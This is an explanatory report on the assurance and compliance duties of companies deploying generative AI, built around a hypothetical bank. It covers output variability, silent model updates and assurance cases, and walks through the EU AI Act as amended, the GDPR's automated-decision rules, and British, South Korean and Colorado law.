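# Assurance and Compliance Duties of Companies That Deploy Generative AI

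## Who is responsible for a deployed AI system, and what assurance means

Generative AI is software that produces text, images or other content in response to a request. Companies use it to answer customers, help staff and prepare decisions about jobs, credit, insurance and care. Few build it themselves. Most rent access to a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives, or buy a product that another firm has built on one. The law still requires these companies, for instance, to give accurate information, treat people fairly and explain decisions. Assurance means checking whether a system deserves trust on such points and showing the evidence to people who have to rely on it, such as a board, a regulator or a customer.

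A hypothetical bank serves households in several countries and runs three AI systems. A chatbot on its website answers customers' questions and can look up accounts and refund fees. A second tool ranks job applicants for the recruiting team. A third reads each loan application and recommends a decision to the loan officer. The bank bought all three from a software vendor, which rents the underlying language model from the company that trained it.

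### One question and one loan application

A customer asks the chatbot whether the bank charges a fee for withdrawing cash in Japan. The bank's website passes the question to the vendor's software, which searches the bank's documents for passages on foreign withdrawals. The software sends these passages to the model provider's servers, along with the question and some standing instructions (be polite, give no investment advice). The provider may add its own instructions and filters. The model's answer then passes through the vendor's filters before appearing on the customer's screen.

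The loan application works similarly. The vendor's software pulls income and debts from the applicant's payslips, adds the bank's lending policy and prompts the model for a recommendation with reasons. A loan officer reads the result and decides.

| | Can see | Can test | Can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | How it trained the model, known weaknesses, the text that reaches its servers | The model in general | The model, its filters, its retirement date |
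| Software vendor | Its own instructions, searches and filters, and the model's replies | The application, with sample documents | The instructions, the document search, the choice of model |
| Bank | Its customers, policies and complaints, and the final output | The whole system from the outside, on its own cases | Its documents, some settings, staff procedures, and whether to use the system at all |

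The table shows wide gaps in what each company can see. The provider could not recognise a wrong answer about Japan because it has never read the bank's fee schedule, and the bank cannot read the provider's instructions. *Position is Power* (2025) describes a general form of this problem, in which each organisation in the chain can add instructions but sees only those it wrote. Legal scholars use the term "accountability horizon" for a company's limited view of anything beyond its direct contractual partners, as *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) explains.

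The horizon matters more for the loan application, since the bank may have to explain a refusal. *AI Supply Chains* (2025) examines a firm in this position, which must explain each prediction but cannot probe its suppliers' models as it would its own. The firm has to build its explanation from those its suppliers give it, and the result can become less and less dependable.

Testing each component separately also leaves gaps. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) gives the example of a workplace mental health chatbot. An employee writes that they feel overwhelmed. A database adds recent messages about deadlines and late nights, a separate service classifies the case as a crisis, and a moment of stress leads to a formal report. Every component may have worked as its maker intended. Similarly, the bank's document search could return last year's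 fee schedule and the model could summarise it accurately, so the answer would give outdated fees.

### Why the bank answers for the result

The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, distinguishes providers from deployers. According to the European Commission's *Article 3* page, a provider develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name or trademark. A deployer uses an AI system under its authority for anything other than personal, non-professional activity. In the example, the model company is the provider of a model, the vendor is the provider of a finished system, and the bank is a deployer. These roles depend on what a company does, so a bank that commissioned its own chatbot and launched it under its own name would also fit the definition of a provider.

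The deployer usually answers to the public for an AI system. The UK Competition and Markets Authority's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) tells businesses that they are responsible for an AI agent in the same way as for an employee, even if someone else designed or supplies it. This makes practical sense because the deployer chose the task, deals with the customer and can switch the system off, while the customer has probably never heard of the vendor.

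*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) shows that data protection law reaches a similar conclusion. A company that decides why and how to process personal data is responsible for the processing, and choosing an AI system to do it is part of that decision. When the Dutch tax authority's scoring system marked thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities as suspected fraudsters, the authority defended itself by arguing that no human had personally decided to discriminate. The Dutch data protection regulator rejected this defence.

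Reed and colleagues themselves raise a serious objection. Regulation assumes that the responsible party knows the risks and can control them, but the bank may be unable to do either, because suppliers keep some weaknesses confidential, are unaware of others, and cannot foresee those that arise only when the components are combined. They would keep the regulated firm primarily responsible but also regulate its suppliers, according to what each knows and controls. They also note that firms have an incentive not to monitor their systems closely, because doing so produces evidence against them, while a firm that hardly looks can plead ignorance.

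They argue that, in practice, even rules that demand a result become something like a due diligence requirement, because regulators publish guidance and look at how a firm manages its risks. If they are right, the bank's evidence of care still matters a good deal after something has gone wrong.

### Why generative AI is harder to assure than ordinary software

A conventional fee calculator contains a rule, such as two percent of the amount with a minimum of three euros. A programmer can read the rule, test amounts around the minimum and expect the same results tomorrow. A language model has no such rule to read or test, and it may give different results for the same amount tomorrow.

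*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) explains why the system's output varies. At each step, the model computes a score for every token (a word or piece of a word) in a fixed vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. The software then typically draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10<sup>94</sup> possible passages of twenty tokens. Suppose that, at the token that determines the answer about Japan, the model gives "yes" a probability of 95% and "no" 5%. About one customer in twenty will get the wrong answer, and a tester who asks once will probably miss it.

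Engineers can set the software to always choose the most likely token, but this does not fully remove the variation. Providers process many customers' requests together, and the size of the batch slightly alters the numerical results, sometimes enough to change which token is chosen when two are nearly tied. *LLM Output Drift* (2025) cites measurements in which accuracy varied by up to 15% between runs at this setting. It also reports that the company Thinking Machines Lab achieved exact repeatability with redesigned software, so the problem is partly one of engineering. A bank that rents its model has little control over that engineering. Repeatability also does not ensure accuracy, since a chatbot can give the same wrong fee every time.

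Models that answer an easy question correctly once sometimes fail when they must answer it correctly every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 easy questions, in groups of four close variants. The best five models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when the test required four correct answers to each of the four variants, sixteen in all. A model that answers a question correctly in five of six tries scores 83% on single-try accuracy, but the chance that four tries picked from those six are all correct is only one in three. The 85.8% figure is not a forecast for the bank's chatbot, because the study kept only questions that some model had failed, and 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception.

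Nobody can fully inspect the model's reasoning. Its knowledge is stored in an enormous set of numbers, and the lending rule isn't written out anywhere among them. If asked for its reasons, the loan assistant will produce some, perhaps that the applicant's debts are high relative to income. It generates this explanation the same way it generates any other text, and Reed and colleagues warn that such an explanation has "no necessary connection with the truth". The bank can still run experiments, for example by lowering the debts in a copy of the application and checking whether the recommendation changes. These show how the assistant behaves in the cases tested, which is less than the bank would learn from reading a rule.

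Agents, which are AI systems that carry out several steps themselves, add a further difficulty. When a customer disputes a fee, the chatbot may look up the account, read the refund policy, issue a credit and write a reply, with each result feeding into the next step. In Hydari and Iqbal's refund example, the same message may lead to a clarifying question in one run, an account check in another and a handover to staff in a third. Small error rates also compound across steps. If each of ten steps succeeds 98% of the time, independently of the others, all ten succeed about 82% of the time.

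*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on 26 simulated airline customer-service tasks, running each task five times. Models that could solve a task often did not solve it in all five runs. Incorrect charges and refunds were the most common rule violation, though the newest models broke the rules much less often. The set of tasks was small, and stronger models have come out since. But the paper's practical point applies to any model: an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant and still be unacceptable without supervision. So the bank needs stronger evidence of reliability for refunds that nobody reviews than for recommendations that a loan officer actually checks.

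### Models that change after the test

Even good evidence goes out of date, and how soon depends on when the provider changes or withdraws the model. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) tested four language models for bias in September 2025. The models decided how much a simulated venture fund should invest in start-ups whose founders differed only in gender, origin and university. A year later, providers had retired two of the models and withdrawn a third from the access route the audit used. The fourth was still available under the same name, but its preference for founders from elite universities had shrunk to about four fifths of its original size. Providers promised anywhere from no notice to six months' notice of such changes.

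One surviving model is too few to show how common such shifts are. But the preference appeared in every model and every round, so an old audit may identify the problem correctly and still misstate its size.

Providers also make silent updates, which *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) defines as changes that materially affect a system's behaviour without public disclosure. All nine model providers in the study offered dated or versioned model names, and five documented a name that customers can "pin" to keep using the same version. None published enough information for an outsider to verify that the model it serves is the one it evaluated. Pinning is worth doing, but a provider can still change the safety filters around a pinned model or how requests are routed.

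Silent changes to a vendor's model are hard to detect from outside. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes a piece of generated database code that passed every test one day and failed one the next, on the same model. The researchers suspected a silent change, but with a single repetition, ordinary variation could equally explain the result. To tell the two apart, a bank has to run its tests many times before and after. Running a downloadable model on its own servers would give the bank control over when the model changes, but the vendor's software around it would remain as opaque.

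### Evaluation, audit, certification and assurance

The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) takes the word "assurance" from accountancy and defines it as measuring, evaluating and communicating the trustworthiness of AI systems. Dias, in *Closing the AI Assurance Divide*, treats evaluation, auditing and certification as tools for this purpose, which companies can apply themselves or leave to outsiders. The tools answer different questions:

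- An evaluation is a designed study of how a system performs for a stated use. The bank might put several hundred fee questions to the chatbot and count the errors. A benchmark score, the result on a standard set of questions, can form part of an evaluation.
- An audit checks a system or an organisation against stated criteria and ends in a report. An auditor might check whether the bank tested the chatbot before each update, as its own policy requires.
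- Certification is an outside body's formal statement that an organisation or product meets a standard. Accreditation sits one level up: it is official recognition that the auditor or certifier is competent and impartial.

A bank can be certified for how it manages AI and still have a chatbot that misstates the fee for Japan. Criteria matter for all these tools because "without standards we have advice, not assurance," according to the UK government guide.

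Researchers don't agree on how to use the terms "audit" and "assurance". *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes them by timing and purpose. In its terms, an audit mainly examines outcomes after release to find what is wrong, while assurance also covers how people built and run the system, continues throughout its life and aims at improvement. The paper acknowledges that other researchers call all of this auditing. When a vendor offers the bank an "audit", the bank should ask what the auditor examined.

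### The argument behind one claim

Safety engineers have long presented their conclusions as assurance cases. *Evaluating Assurance Cases as Text-Attributed Graphs for Structure and Provenance Analysis* (2026) describes an assurance case as a set of structured arguments, supported by evidence, that a system has certain properties in a particular context. *Compliance-by-Construction Argument Graphs* (2026) applies this format to AI-assisted decisions.

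Suppose the bank claims that "the chatbot states our fee rules correctly". As it stands, the claim commits the bank to very little, because it leaves open which version, which rules and how often. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a work on robots and similar machines, asks for more: the claim should name the system and model versions, the tasks, the operating conditions and the acceptable risk, and the case should state which changes call for a new check. A usable version might look like this:

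- Claim: when customers ask in English about a fee on the December 2026 schedule, the current chatbot, on a named model version, gives the right amount and conditions at least 99% of the time.
- Evidence: the bank drew 300 fee questions at random from recent customer messages and put each to the chatbot once. Two employees who know the schedule marked the answers and found no errors.
- Reasons why the evidence supports the claim: the questions came from real customers, the markers were competent, and the bank tested the version it now uses. If the chatbot really got 1% of such questions wrong, 300 correct answers in a row would occur only about 5% of the time.
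- Changes that require a new test: a new fee schedule, model version, set of instructions or document search.

The reasons deserve the closest look because they can be wrong even when the evidence is true. For example, the sample may have contained only short, clear questions, while customers in the middle of a long complaint may get worse answers. Someone at the bank also has to defend the choice of 99%, which allows 500 wrong answers a month if customers ask 50,000 fee questions.

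Companies and their critics use several kinds of evidence to support or dispute claims about a deployed AI system. When weighing any of it, it helps to ask who measured what, on which version of the system, and how closely the conditions matched real use.

| Evidence | What it measures | Who produces it | Which version | Closeness to real use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rulings | What went wrong in a particular case | Courts and regulators | The one in use at the time, often gone since | Real, but a single dispute |
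| Self-assessments and surveys | What companies report about their own practice | The companies' staff | Often unstated | Procedures more than results |
| Tests before release | Answers to chosen questions, and resistance to deliberate attacks (red-teaming) | Provider, vendor or deployer | The one on the test day | Depends on the questions |
| Statistical audits | Differences in outcomes between groups | Auditors or researchers | The one that produced the data | Real decisions or made-up applicants |
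| Experiments | How people respond to AI advice or to a notice that AI is in use | Mostly researchers | The one in the study, sometimes a mock-up | Controlled conditions |
| Monitoring and incident reports | Errors, complaints and near misses | Mostly deployers and providers | Usually the current one | Real, but limited to what someone notices |
| Independent audits and certification | Fit with criteria or a standard | Outside bodies | The one on the audit date | Varies; some never examine an answer |

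The bank would learn more about whether the fee claim holds from a monthly review of real conversations than from the model provider's benchmark scores, because no public benchmark contains this bank's fee schedule.

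## What AI and data protection laws require in Europe and South Korea

Two European Union laws determine most of what the bank must be able to show about its AI systems. The AI Act sets duties for particular uses of AI. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, restricts decisions that software makes about people without real human involvement. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the AI Act considerably. It postponed the strictest duties and softened some others, so older summaries of the act often give the wrong dates. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) is a copy of the act that marks new wording in green and deleted wording in red.

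### Which of the bank's systems are high-risk

The AI Act bans a few practices, such as social scoring, applies transparency rules to some systems, including chatbots, and places its strictest duties on high-risk systems. Most AI falls under none of these rules. Some systems are high-risk because they belong to a regulated product, such as a medical device, that has to pass an outside check, and others because their use is listed in the act's Annex III. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives CV-sorting software and credit scoring that denies people a loan as examples of high-risk uses, and these fit the bank's ranking tool and loan assistant quite well. The chatbot is not high-risk as long as it only answers questions and refunds fees, but it would become so if the bank let it turn away loan customers after a few questions about their income.

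Article 6(3) exempts listed systems that pose no significant risk, for example because they perform a narrow procedural task or only prepare material for a later assessment. Software that converts CVs into a common format might qualify. But a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk. The GDPR defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as performance at work or economic situation. A tool could hardly rank applicants or assess borrowers without profiling them.

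Under the draft classification guidelines that the Commission issued in May 2026, a loan assistant can be high-risk even if a loan officer makes the decision, because human involvement does not take a system out of the high-risk class. The act's structure supports this reading. It requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so that oversight can hardly also exempt them. Neither draft nor final guidelines bind the courts. Still, a bank whose vendor claims an exemption from the high-risk class should ask for the written assessment that the act requires in such cases, because if the vendor is wrong, the bank has deployer duties it doesn't know about.

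### When the duties start

These are the dates in the act's own text as amended:

| Date | What starts to apply | What it means for the bank |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain practices; staff AI literacy | Staff training, and no software that reads job applicants' emotions from their faces |
| 27 July 2026 | Softer literacy duty; wider permission to use sensitive data in bias checks | The bank may run such checks itself |
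| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining rules, including transparency (Article 50) | Customers must know that the chatbot is AI |
| 2 December 2026 | Marking of AI-generated content by systems already on the market before 2 August 2026; ban on AI that makes intimate images of people without consent | The grace period for the vendor's older chatbot is over |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the uses in Annex III | Ranking tool and loan assistant |
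| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products | None of the three systems |

An exception in Article 111 may matter more to the bank than any of these dates. If a high-risk system is on the market before the high-risk duties start, they apply to it only once its design changes significantly. Under the preamble to the European Union's amendment, the relevant date is when the first unit went on the market. A vendor that sells its first copy of a ranking tool in November 2027 can still sell the same design in 2029 without meeting those duties. The exception also covers deployers, so it benefits the banks that buy the tool. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

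It is unclear how long the exception lasts for a product built on a language model, because the act doesn't define a significant change of design. Replacing the underlying model looks like a significant change, but an unannounced update by the model company might or might not be. Model companies often retire models, so the bank would be unwise to plan on the exception lasting for years.

### What the bank has to do already

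Article 4 once required companies to ensure, as best they could, "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among staff. They must now take measures to support its development, but they need not guarantee any particular level for any individual. Lawmakers argued that the stricter duty did not suit every kind of company and burdened small ones most. The bank must still fit its measures to what its staff know and whom the system affects, so loan officers need different training from the marketing team. The duty also covers outsiders who operate the system for the bank, such as a contracted call centre. A training record would be reasonable evidence of compliance, though it would show little about whether staff can spot a bad recommendation.

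Article 50 requires the chatbot's provider, normally the vendor, to design it so that people learn they are dealing with AI no later than the start of the conversation, unless this is obvious to a reasonably attentive person. The bank should still check that the notice is there after its web designers have added the chatbot to the site. If the bank had the chatbot developed and launched it under its own name, the bank itself has this duty.

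Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must also mark the output in a form that other software can detect. Providers whose systems were on the market before 2 August 2026 had four extra months to comply, until 2 December. Deployers must disclose deepfakes, meaning generated or altered images, audio or video that would pass for real. A promotional video in which an artificial version of the bank's chief executive appears to speak would need such a disclosure. Deployers must also disclose AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. This duty does not cover an answer to one customer about fees.

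#### Sensitive data for bias checks

The bank needs to know or estimate applicants' ethnicity to find out whether the ranking tool disadvantages an ethnic minority. The GDPR generally prohibits processing data on ethnicity, health, religion, sexual orientation and a few other matters. Before the amendment, the AI Act made an exception only for providers of high-risk systems. The new Article 4a extends the exception to deployers and to other AI systems, but states that it creates no obligation to check for such bias.

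To use sensitive data under Article 4a, the bank must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It must limit and document access, use safeguards such as replacing names with codes, and delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends. Nobody else may receive or access the data, which on a strict reading is a problem if the bank wants an outside auditor to run the analysis. Sex and age are not on the GDPR's list of sensitive data, so the bank can test for differences between men and women without relying on Article 4a, though it still needs an ordinary legal basis for the processing.

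### Duties for the ranking tool and the loan assistant

From 2 December 2027, unless the exception for older systems applies, Article 26 requires the bank to:

- use each system according to the provider's instructions, and monitor how it works;
- assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support;
- make sure that any input data it controls is relevant and sufficiently representative;
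- keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, where it has control of them;
- tell the provider and the authorities if the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, and suspend its use (it must report serious incidents as well);
- inform staff and their representatives before using a high-risk system on them at work;
- tell job and loan applicants that a high-risk system is involved in decisions about them.

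A financial institution that follows the internal governance rules in financial services law counts as meeting the monitoring duty. For the loan assistant, the bank has to ensure that payslips and debt records reach the system complete and legible. It has no comparable control over the data the model company used for training.

What the bank must do depends largely on the provider's instructions. If they require a person to review every refusal, a loan officer who approves a batch of refusals unread puts the bank in breach. If they are vague, the bank has little to comply with and little to rely on when something goes wrong. The provider must also test a high-risk system before release against metrics and thresholds set in advance. The act lets the provider choose both, so the bank should ask for them before it signs the contract. The CE marking on a recruitment or credit system is the provider's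 own statement that it has met the requirements, because the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself. The act requires outside bodies mainly for biometric systems and regulated products.

#### The fundamental rights impact assessment

Before first using certain high-risk systems, some deployers must write down how they will use the system, for how long and how often, whom it will affect and how it could harm those people. They must also describe how people will oversee the system and what will happen if things go wrong, including how to complain. They then send this document to the supervising authority.

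Article 27 imposes this duty on public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and any company that uses AI to assess people's creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. The bank must therefore do an assessment for the loan assistant but, as an ordinary private employer, not for the ranking tool. This is odd, because being turned down for a job can hurt as much as being turned down for a loan. The GDPR partly fills the gap by requiring a separate impact assessment wherever processing is likely to put people's rights at high risk, which a system that ranks job applicants probably does. After the amendment, a company that must do both assessments can refer to relevant parts of the data protection assessment in the Article 27 one or copy them into it, and the Commission's AI Office is to provide a questionnaire template.

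#### Explanations and fines

Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on the output of a listed high-risk system. If the bank makes such a decision, and it significantly affects someone in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or rights, they can ask for a clear account of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision doesn't have to be fully automated, so a refused borrower has this right even if a loan officer considered the case carefully. The amendment did not postpone Article 86, but the rules that define high-risk systems start only in December 2027. If someone invoked the article today, the bank could object that those rules don't apply yet.

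The maximum fine for breaching the deployer duties in Article 26 or the transparency rules in Article 50 is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A bank with a turnover of €2 billion could therefore be fined up to €60 million. The maximum is €35 million or 7% for banned practices, and €7.5 million or 1% for giving authorities misleading information. For small and medium-sized companies, the lower of the two amounts applies, and the amendment extended this to somewhat larger "small mid-caps" for everything except the banned practices. The act's list of breaches with these maximums does not include the literacy duty or the fundamental rights assessment, so penalties for those depend on national law.

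### How a deployer becomes a provider

The bank could unintentionally take on the vendor's much heavier duties. Under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, a deployer becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name or trademark on the system, substantially modifies it, or changes the purpose of another system in a way that makes that system high-risk.

Changing a system's purpose is probably the easiest mistake to make. Suppose the bank licenses a general office assistant for drafting emails, and a recruiter starts pasting in CVs and asking for the ten best candidates. If the bank adopts this as its practice, it has turned a general-purpose system into a recruitment system. It would then need a risk management process, technical documentation, testing against thresholds, a quality management system and a conformity assessment, even though it cannot see how the product works internally.

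Under the amendment, the original provider in such a case must supply enough documentation to assess compliance, disclose the system's known limitations and failure modes, and give technical access for testing. It doesn't have to do any of this if it clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. Procurement staff should check the licence terms for such a clause, because it can leave the bank with all the duties and no help from the provider.

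Article 25 also requires the vendor of a high-risk product, such as the loan assistant, to have a written agreement with the company that supplies its language model. The agreement must set out the information and technical access the vendor needs to comply. The amendment made breaches of this rule punishable by fines of up to €15 million or 3%. The rule should help the companies see more of each other's work, but the bank is not a party to the agreement and will benefit only through what the vendor passes on.

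### Technical standards and the delay

The act's requirements for high-risk systems are broad. Article 15, for example, requires an appropriate level of accuracy but doesn't specify how to measure it for a loan assistant. Harmonised standards are meant to supply the detail. The European Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that it asks the European standards organisations to write a standard, reviews the result and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.

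Once a standard is published, a high-risk system that conforms to it "or parts thereof" is presumed to meet the requirements those parts cover, according to the European Commission's request to the standards bodies. An authority that thinks the system falls short of those requirements then has to show why. The presumption does not extend to requirements outside the standard. A provider may prove compliance without following the standards, but this takes more work and the outcome is less certain.

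The standards are late, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026. In May 2023, the Commission asked two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write them by April 2025. They missed that deadline and an extended one of August 2025. By October 2026, one standard for high-risk systems had appeared in the Official Journal and the rest were still in development. The Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models like the one the bank's systems are built on.

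The published standard, EN 18286, covers quality management, meaning how a provider organises responsibilities, documentation, testing and control over a system's life. CEN and CENELEC finished it in July 2026, and Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of technology rules, dates its legal effect to 14 October. The standard changes less for the bank than CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) suggests when it claims that "This standard changes everything." It is for providers and corresponds to Article 17 of the act, so a vendor that follows it has evidence of an orderly process. It provides no presumption that the ranking tool is accurate or treats applicants fairly, which is what the bank most needs to know.

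#### Did the delay fix anything?

The high-risk duties for listed uses were originally due on 2 August 2026. The Commission proposed postponing them, and the European Union appears to have kept the Commission's reasoning largely unchanged in the preamble it adopted. Standards, guidance and national authorities were all late. Enforcing the duties on the original date would have forced providers to guess what compliance meant, at a cost lawmakers considered disproportionate, and authorities in different countries might have reached different answers. A vendor that built a costly testing programme in 2026 could have found in 2027 that the standard required something else.

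Critics reply that the delay moved the deadline without making anyone finish the overdue work that had caused the problem. The Commission had first proposed to link the start of the duties to the availability of standards or other support, but the final text has fixed dates. If the standards bodies miss another deadline, companies will be in the same position in December 2027 as they were in the summer of 2026. Applicants also wait sixteen months longer for the act's protections, and the exception for older systems rewards vendors who sell before the new date. Companies that had prepared on time gained little, since the amendment appeared in the Official Journal only nine days before the old deadline.

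The critics are right that the amendment doesn't guarantee the standards will be ready. Under the preamble, the Commission should have supporting measures in place "in due time", but there is no consequence if it doesn't. But the appearance of EN 18286 shows that the extra time can produce results. Fixed dates also let the bank put a deadline in its contracts, which it could not have done if the date had depended on the standards bodies. Whether the delay was worthwhile depends on how many of the remaining standards arrive well before December 2027, especially those on risk management, data and accuracy.

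Speeding up work on the standards may also conflict with making that work more open. On 27 November 2026, the European Ombudsman called for more openness in how the standards bodies work (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Openness matters here because the standards will in practice settle questions of fairness and acceptable error that the legislators left undecided.

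### Decisions by software under the GDPR

The GDPR already applies to both the ranking tool and the loan assistant, even if the AI Act's dates change. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. Even then, the company must have safeguards. For contracts and consent, these must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

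In the SCHUFA case of December 2023, the EU Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to make a contract. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that someone will repay. A woman whom a lender had refused asked the agency how it had arrived at her score. It gave only general information, citing trade secrecy, and argued that lenders made the decisions. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led to refusal in almost every instance. The ruling greatly weakened the argument, available to lenders for years, that a refusal was not solely automated if a person signed it.

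Part of the reasoning was that counting only the lender's decision would leave a gap in protection, because the lender would owe an explanation without knowing how the score worked, and the agency that knew would owe none. A court might treat the bank differently, because the loan assistant runs on its behalf and no separate agency sells it a score. But the central idea still applies, so if loan officers nearly always follow the assistant's recommendations, their signatures may carry little legal weight.

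Suppose officers followed the recommendation in 990 of 1,000 cases. This alone wouldn't prove that the decisions were automated, since good recommendations should produce frequent agreement. The bank would need to show what else the officers looked at, how long they spent and what happened in the ten cases where they disagreed. The ranking tool may carry more legal risk, because if recruiters open only the top 50 of 600 applications, software alone has rejected the other 550 people.

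#### What an explanation has to contain

People subject to automated decisions can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice explained this phrase in February 2025, in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about ten euros a month because an automated credit check suggested she could not afford it. The court held that the company responsible for the check must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. Providing a complex formula is not sufficient, though explaining how far different data would have changed the result may be. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the disputed information to the authority or court, which then weighs the interests on both sides.

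The loan assistant's own explanations for a recommendation are unlikely to meet this standard, because they may not match what produced it. The bank would do better to vary the application data, as the court suggested, provided it runs each altered application several times. It could then give the applicant a statement that they can use and an authority can check, such as "With monthly debts €200 lower, the system would have recommended approval in nine of ten runs."

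Breaches of these rights can bring fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover. The 2026 amendment to the AI Act did not change Article 22 of the GDPR, but the Commission proposed rewording it in a separate package in November 2025. The new text would list when fully automated decisions are allowed and make clear that a decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made it. This would make it easier for the bank to automate small loans, but the bank would still have to provide safeguards. It should not rely on the proposal when designing a system for use now.

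### The looser British rule

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, then relaxed its rules on automated decisions in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. A company there may make significant decisions about people solely by automated means on most of the ordinary legal grounds for processing data, whereas EU law allows this only under three exceptions. The old restrictions largely remain for decisions that use sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. For all significant automated decisions, the company must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention.

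The British act also defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement", and the extent of profiling is relevant to whether involvement is meaningful. The rule would still apply to a bank whose loan officer merely clicks "confirm". The bank could therefore let the loan assistant decide small loans by itself for British customers, provided that refused applicants can reach someone able to change the outcome. To use the same procedure for customers in France, it would first have to show that the decision falls under one of the EU's exceptions. A bank that wants one procedure for both countries will have to follow the EU rule.

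### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026 and covers companies that develop AI or offer products and services based on it, including foreign companies whose activities affect the Korean market. Its "high-impact" class resembles the EU's high-risk class and includes hiring and loan screening. Companies must tell users in advance when a service relies on high-impact or generative AI, and label generated content. For high-impact AI, they must also manage risks, provide human oversight, protect users, have a plan for explaining results, and keep records of all this. They should also try to carry out an impact assessment. If the bank opened its chatbot to customers in Seoul, it would have to tell them in advance that the chatbot uses generative AI. The bank's duties as the user of a purchased hiring tool are less clear, because the act separates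 companies that offer AI-based services from those that only use them. The maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the government announced a grace period of at least a year before imposing any fines.

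## What US state and federal law requires

The United States has no general federal law on companies' use of AI. A bank with American customers has to follow state laws, which differ a good deal, along with older federal statutes on credit, employment and consumer protection. Two of the most demanding state regimes, Colorado's and California's, start on 1 January 2027. Both cover automated decision-making technology (ADMT), the states' term for software that processes personal data to make decisions about people. In Colorado, the term also covers software that processes personal data to guide or assist those decisions. Suppose the bank lends and hires in Colorado and California, and also recruits in Chicago and New York.

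### Colorado's replacement for its 2024 act

Colorado passed a broad law on high-risk AI in 2024 but never applied it. The legislature postponed it, and in May 2026 the governor signed a much narrower replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*. According to Davis Polk's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Landmark AI Act*, the new act drops the mandatory risk-management programmes, the impact assessments, the detailed consumer disclosures, and the duty to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. Colorado now mostly requires companies to tell people about the system and to deal with mistakes afterwards.

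So the new act does not require the bank to test its ranking tool for bias. Skipping the test would be unwise, though, because Colorado's ordinary discrimination law still applies and, under the act, using ADMT is no defence to a claim.

The act covers decisions on education, employment, housing, financial or lending services, insurance, health care and essential government services. Small companies have the same duties as large ones. Insurers subject to Colorado's separate law on insurance algorithms count as compliant in their insurance business. Most of the act does not apply to health organisations covered by the federal health privacy law HIPAA, except as employers. Banks have no similar exemption. The 2024 act would have treated a bank as compliant if its regulator examined it under equivalent AI rules, but the new act drops that clause and gives lenders only a simpler way to send notices.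 The act does not cover fraud prevention or anti-money-laundering controls, so the bank's software for spotting stolen cards is not affected.

#### When a system "materially influences" a decision

The duties apply only if the system's output materially influences a consequential decision. The output must be more than a minimal ("de minimis") factor and must affect the outcome, for example by ranking, scoring or recommending. The duties do not cover clerical uses or tools that only summarise or organise information for a person to review.

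The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) offered two possible tests for whether an AI output influenced a decision. Both presume influence if the output concerns the individual, the decision-maker saw it or it screened what they saw, and the outcome matches it. If a loan officer reads the loan assistant's recommendation to refuse an applicant, then reads the payslips and the credit report, and refuses, all three conditions are met and the bank would have to rebut the presumption.

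The tests differ mainly in how hard that is:

- Under Standard 1, a minimal factor is one with only a trivial or incidental effect. The bank could show, for instance, that the officer recorded a judgement before the recommendation appeared.
- Under Standard 2, a factor can be minimal if other information played a significantly larger role. The bank could show that the officer independently reviewed substantial other information that supported the refusal, and had the knowledge and authority to decide.

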